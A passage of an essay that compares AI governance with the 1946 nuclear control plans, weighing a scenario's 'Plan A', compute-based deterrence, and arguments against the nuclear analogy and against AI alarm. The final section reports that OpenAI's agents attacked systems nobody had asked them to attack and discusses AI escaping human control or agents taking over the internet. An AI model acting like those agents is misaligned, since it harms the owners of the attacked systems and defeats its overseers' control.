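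The authors recommend this plan but do not expect governments to adopt it. They chose a detailed story because they think most AI policies look worse once someone tries to describe how they would succeed. Lilienthal's board and Baruch both left the length of the stages open, which is harder to do in a story that runs year by year.

Plan A, like the 1946 plan, aims to let knowledge spread while governments watch the physical equipment. But it has no counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority's monopoly. Many companies would keep building AI in their own countries, which is closer to the inspected national plants that the board rejected. The board feared that rivals running dangerous plants would always suspect one another. Plan A is meant to address that suspicion by letting rivals see one another's research.

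Plan A also resembles the board's plan in seeking a balance between rivals. It would let other companies catch up and would deliberately create "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its computing power. The phrase adapts the Cold War idea that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. Hatz describes a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter countries from trying to dominate the others.

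Inspection can show a rival what to bomb, and Plan A would use that exposure to deter attacks. Each side is supposed to be able to hit the other's data centers. But this keeps the peace only if neither side gains by striking first. If one country could destroy its rival's computing power and protect its own, the danger of revealing targets would return. A direct attack would be much riskier than in 1946, however, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

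Public research could also help someone cheat. If every company publishes its improvements, a secret project can use them without doing the research itself, and it needs fewer chips. Supplements to the scenario cover covert projects and verification as separate problems, so the danger has not been overlooked. But the plan works only if hidden data centers are found faster than published research makes them smaller.

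Letting other companies catch up is also risky. Hatz reports that Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, who modelled technology races mathematically, found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. If Plan A's agreement collapsed, many competitors would be close to the same goal. Lilienthal's board accepted a similar risk because it expected the American lead to disappear anyway.

Plan A does not lock in one country's lead, which Boudreaux and others criticized the Baruch plan for doing. For the same reason, it would be very hard to get approved in Washington. Truman refused to give up an arsenal of about seven bombs without a guarantee, and a president who signed this agreement would be asking the world's most valuable companies to share their research with China.

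### The case against the analogy

Critics say the comparison leads people to look for one dangerous substance and one agency to control it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. A bomb has one purpose, while AI systems diagnose illness, write software, screen job applicants and help to choose targets. A hospital regulator and an arms control inspector would need different information about the same model. On this view, years spent negotiating an "IAEA for AI" would delay rules that could prevent ordinary harm.

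The critics can also point to a difference in what countries gain by continuing to build. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. This gave the superpowers a reason to accept limits. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so a government that is ahead may always want to go further.

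Some of this criticism applies only to part of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to build and uses physical equipment that governments can monitor. He suggests learning from genetic engineering for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, and from the internet for AI with minimal risks. This is a better way to use history than choosing one analogy for all AI. But dangerous AI can become easier to obtain as it gets cheaper, so a nuclear-style agreement might last only as long as the most dangerous AI stays expensive.

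The critics also make nuclear technology sound simpler than it was. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that no hard line separated peaceful from dangerous uses, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw one. Governments negotiated the line. Lilienthal's board had expected this, and wanted the proposed international authority to keep redrawing the line as scientists learned more.

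Hatz defends the analogy more broadly, arguing that an analogy can be useful because of the differences between the two cases. Someone who asks why IAEA inspections would not work for software learns that governments may do better to monitor hardware. Nuclear history also provides precise terms for describing strategic rivalry, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss by showing that governments once took similar ones seriously.

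The first of these uses is the easiest to defend, though it requires knowing AI at least as well as nuclear history. The last is easy to overstate, because the Acheson–Lilienthal plan shows that a government can propose giving up a powerful technology, but no government has ever carried out such a plan. Borrowed terms can also mislead. "Mutually assured compute destruction" makes the strategy sound as reliable as nuclear deterrence, but nobody has tested whether threats to data centers would deter a government that thought it was about to win.

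### The case against the alarm

People who doubt the danger itself can use the same history. The atomic scientists could calculate how a chain reaction would grow, and the first test confirmed their basic claim three weeks before Hiroshima. Nobody has a comparable calculation showing that AI will escape human control. Amodei's main example did little damage, and a doubter can say that it showed a faulty product, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix. Getting from that example to a takeover of the internet requires forecasting how machines, companies and governments will behave. Franck's committee predicted the physics well but misjudged how governments would behave, because it did not expect deterrence to work.

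The Manhattan Project also began with a mistaken fear, since the German program that Einstein warned Roosevelt about in 1939 made almost no progress. Sacks and others now argue that slowing AI development would let China catch up, and Amodei accepts a version of this argument. A skeptic could reasonably ask whether experts are again helping to start the race they fear.

These objections justify demanding evidence, but they do not show that the danger is imaginary. OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. The mistake about Germany came from having too little information about a secret program, which is a reason to use outside evaluators and talk to China, not to ignore the warning. Amodei gave his forecast a date, so by September 2027 readers should be able to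 judge whether AI systems have become as capable as he feared, even if no swarm of agents has taken over the internet.
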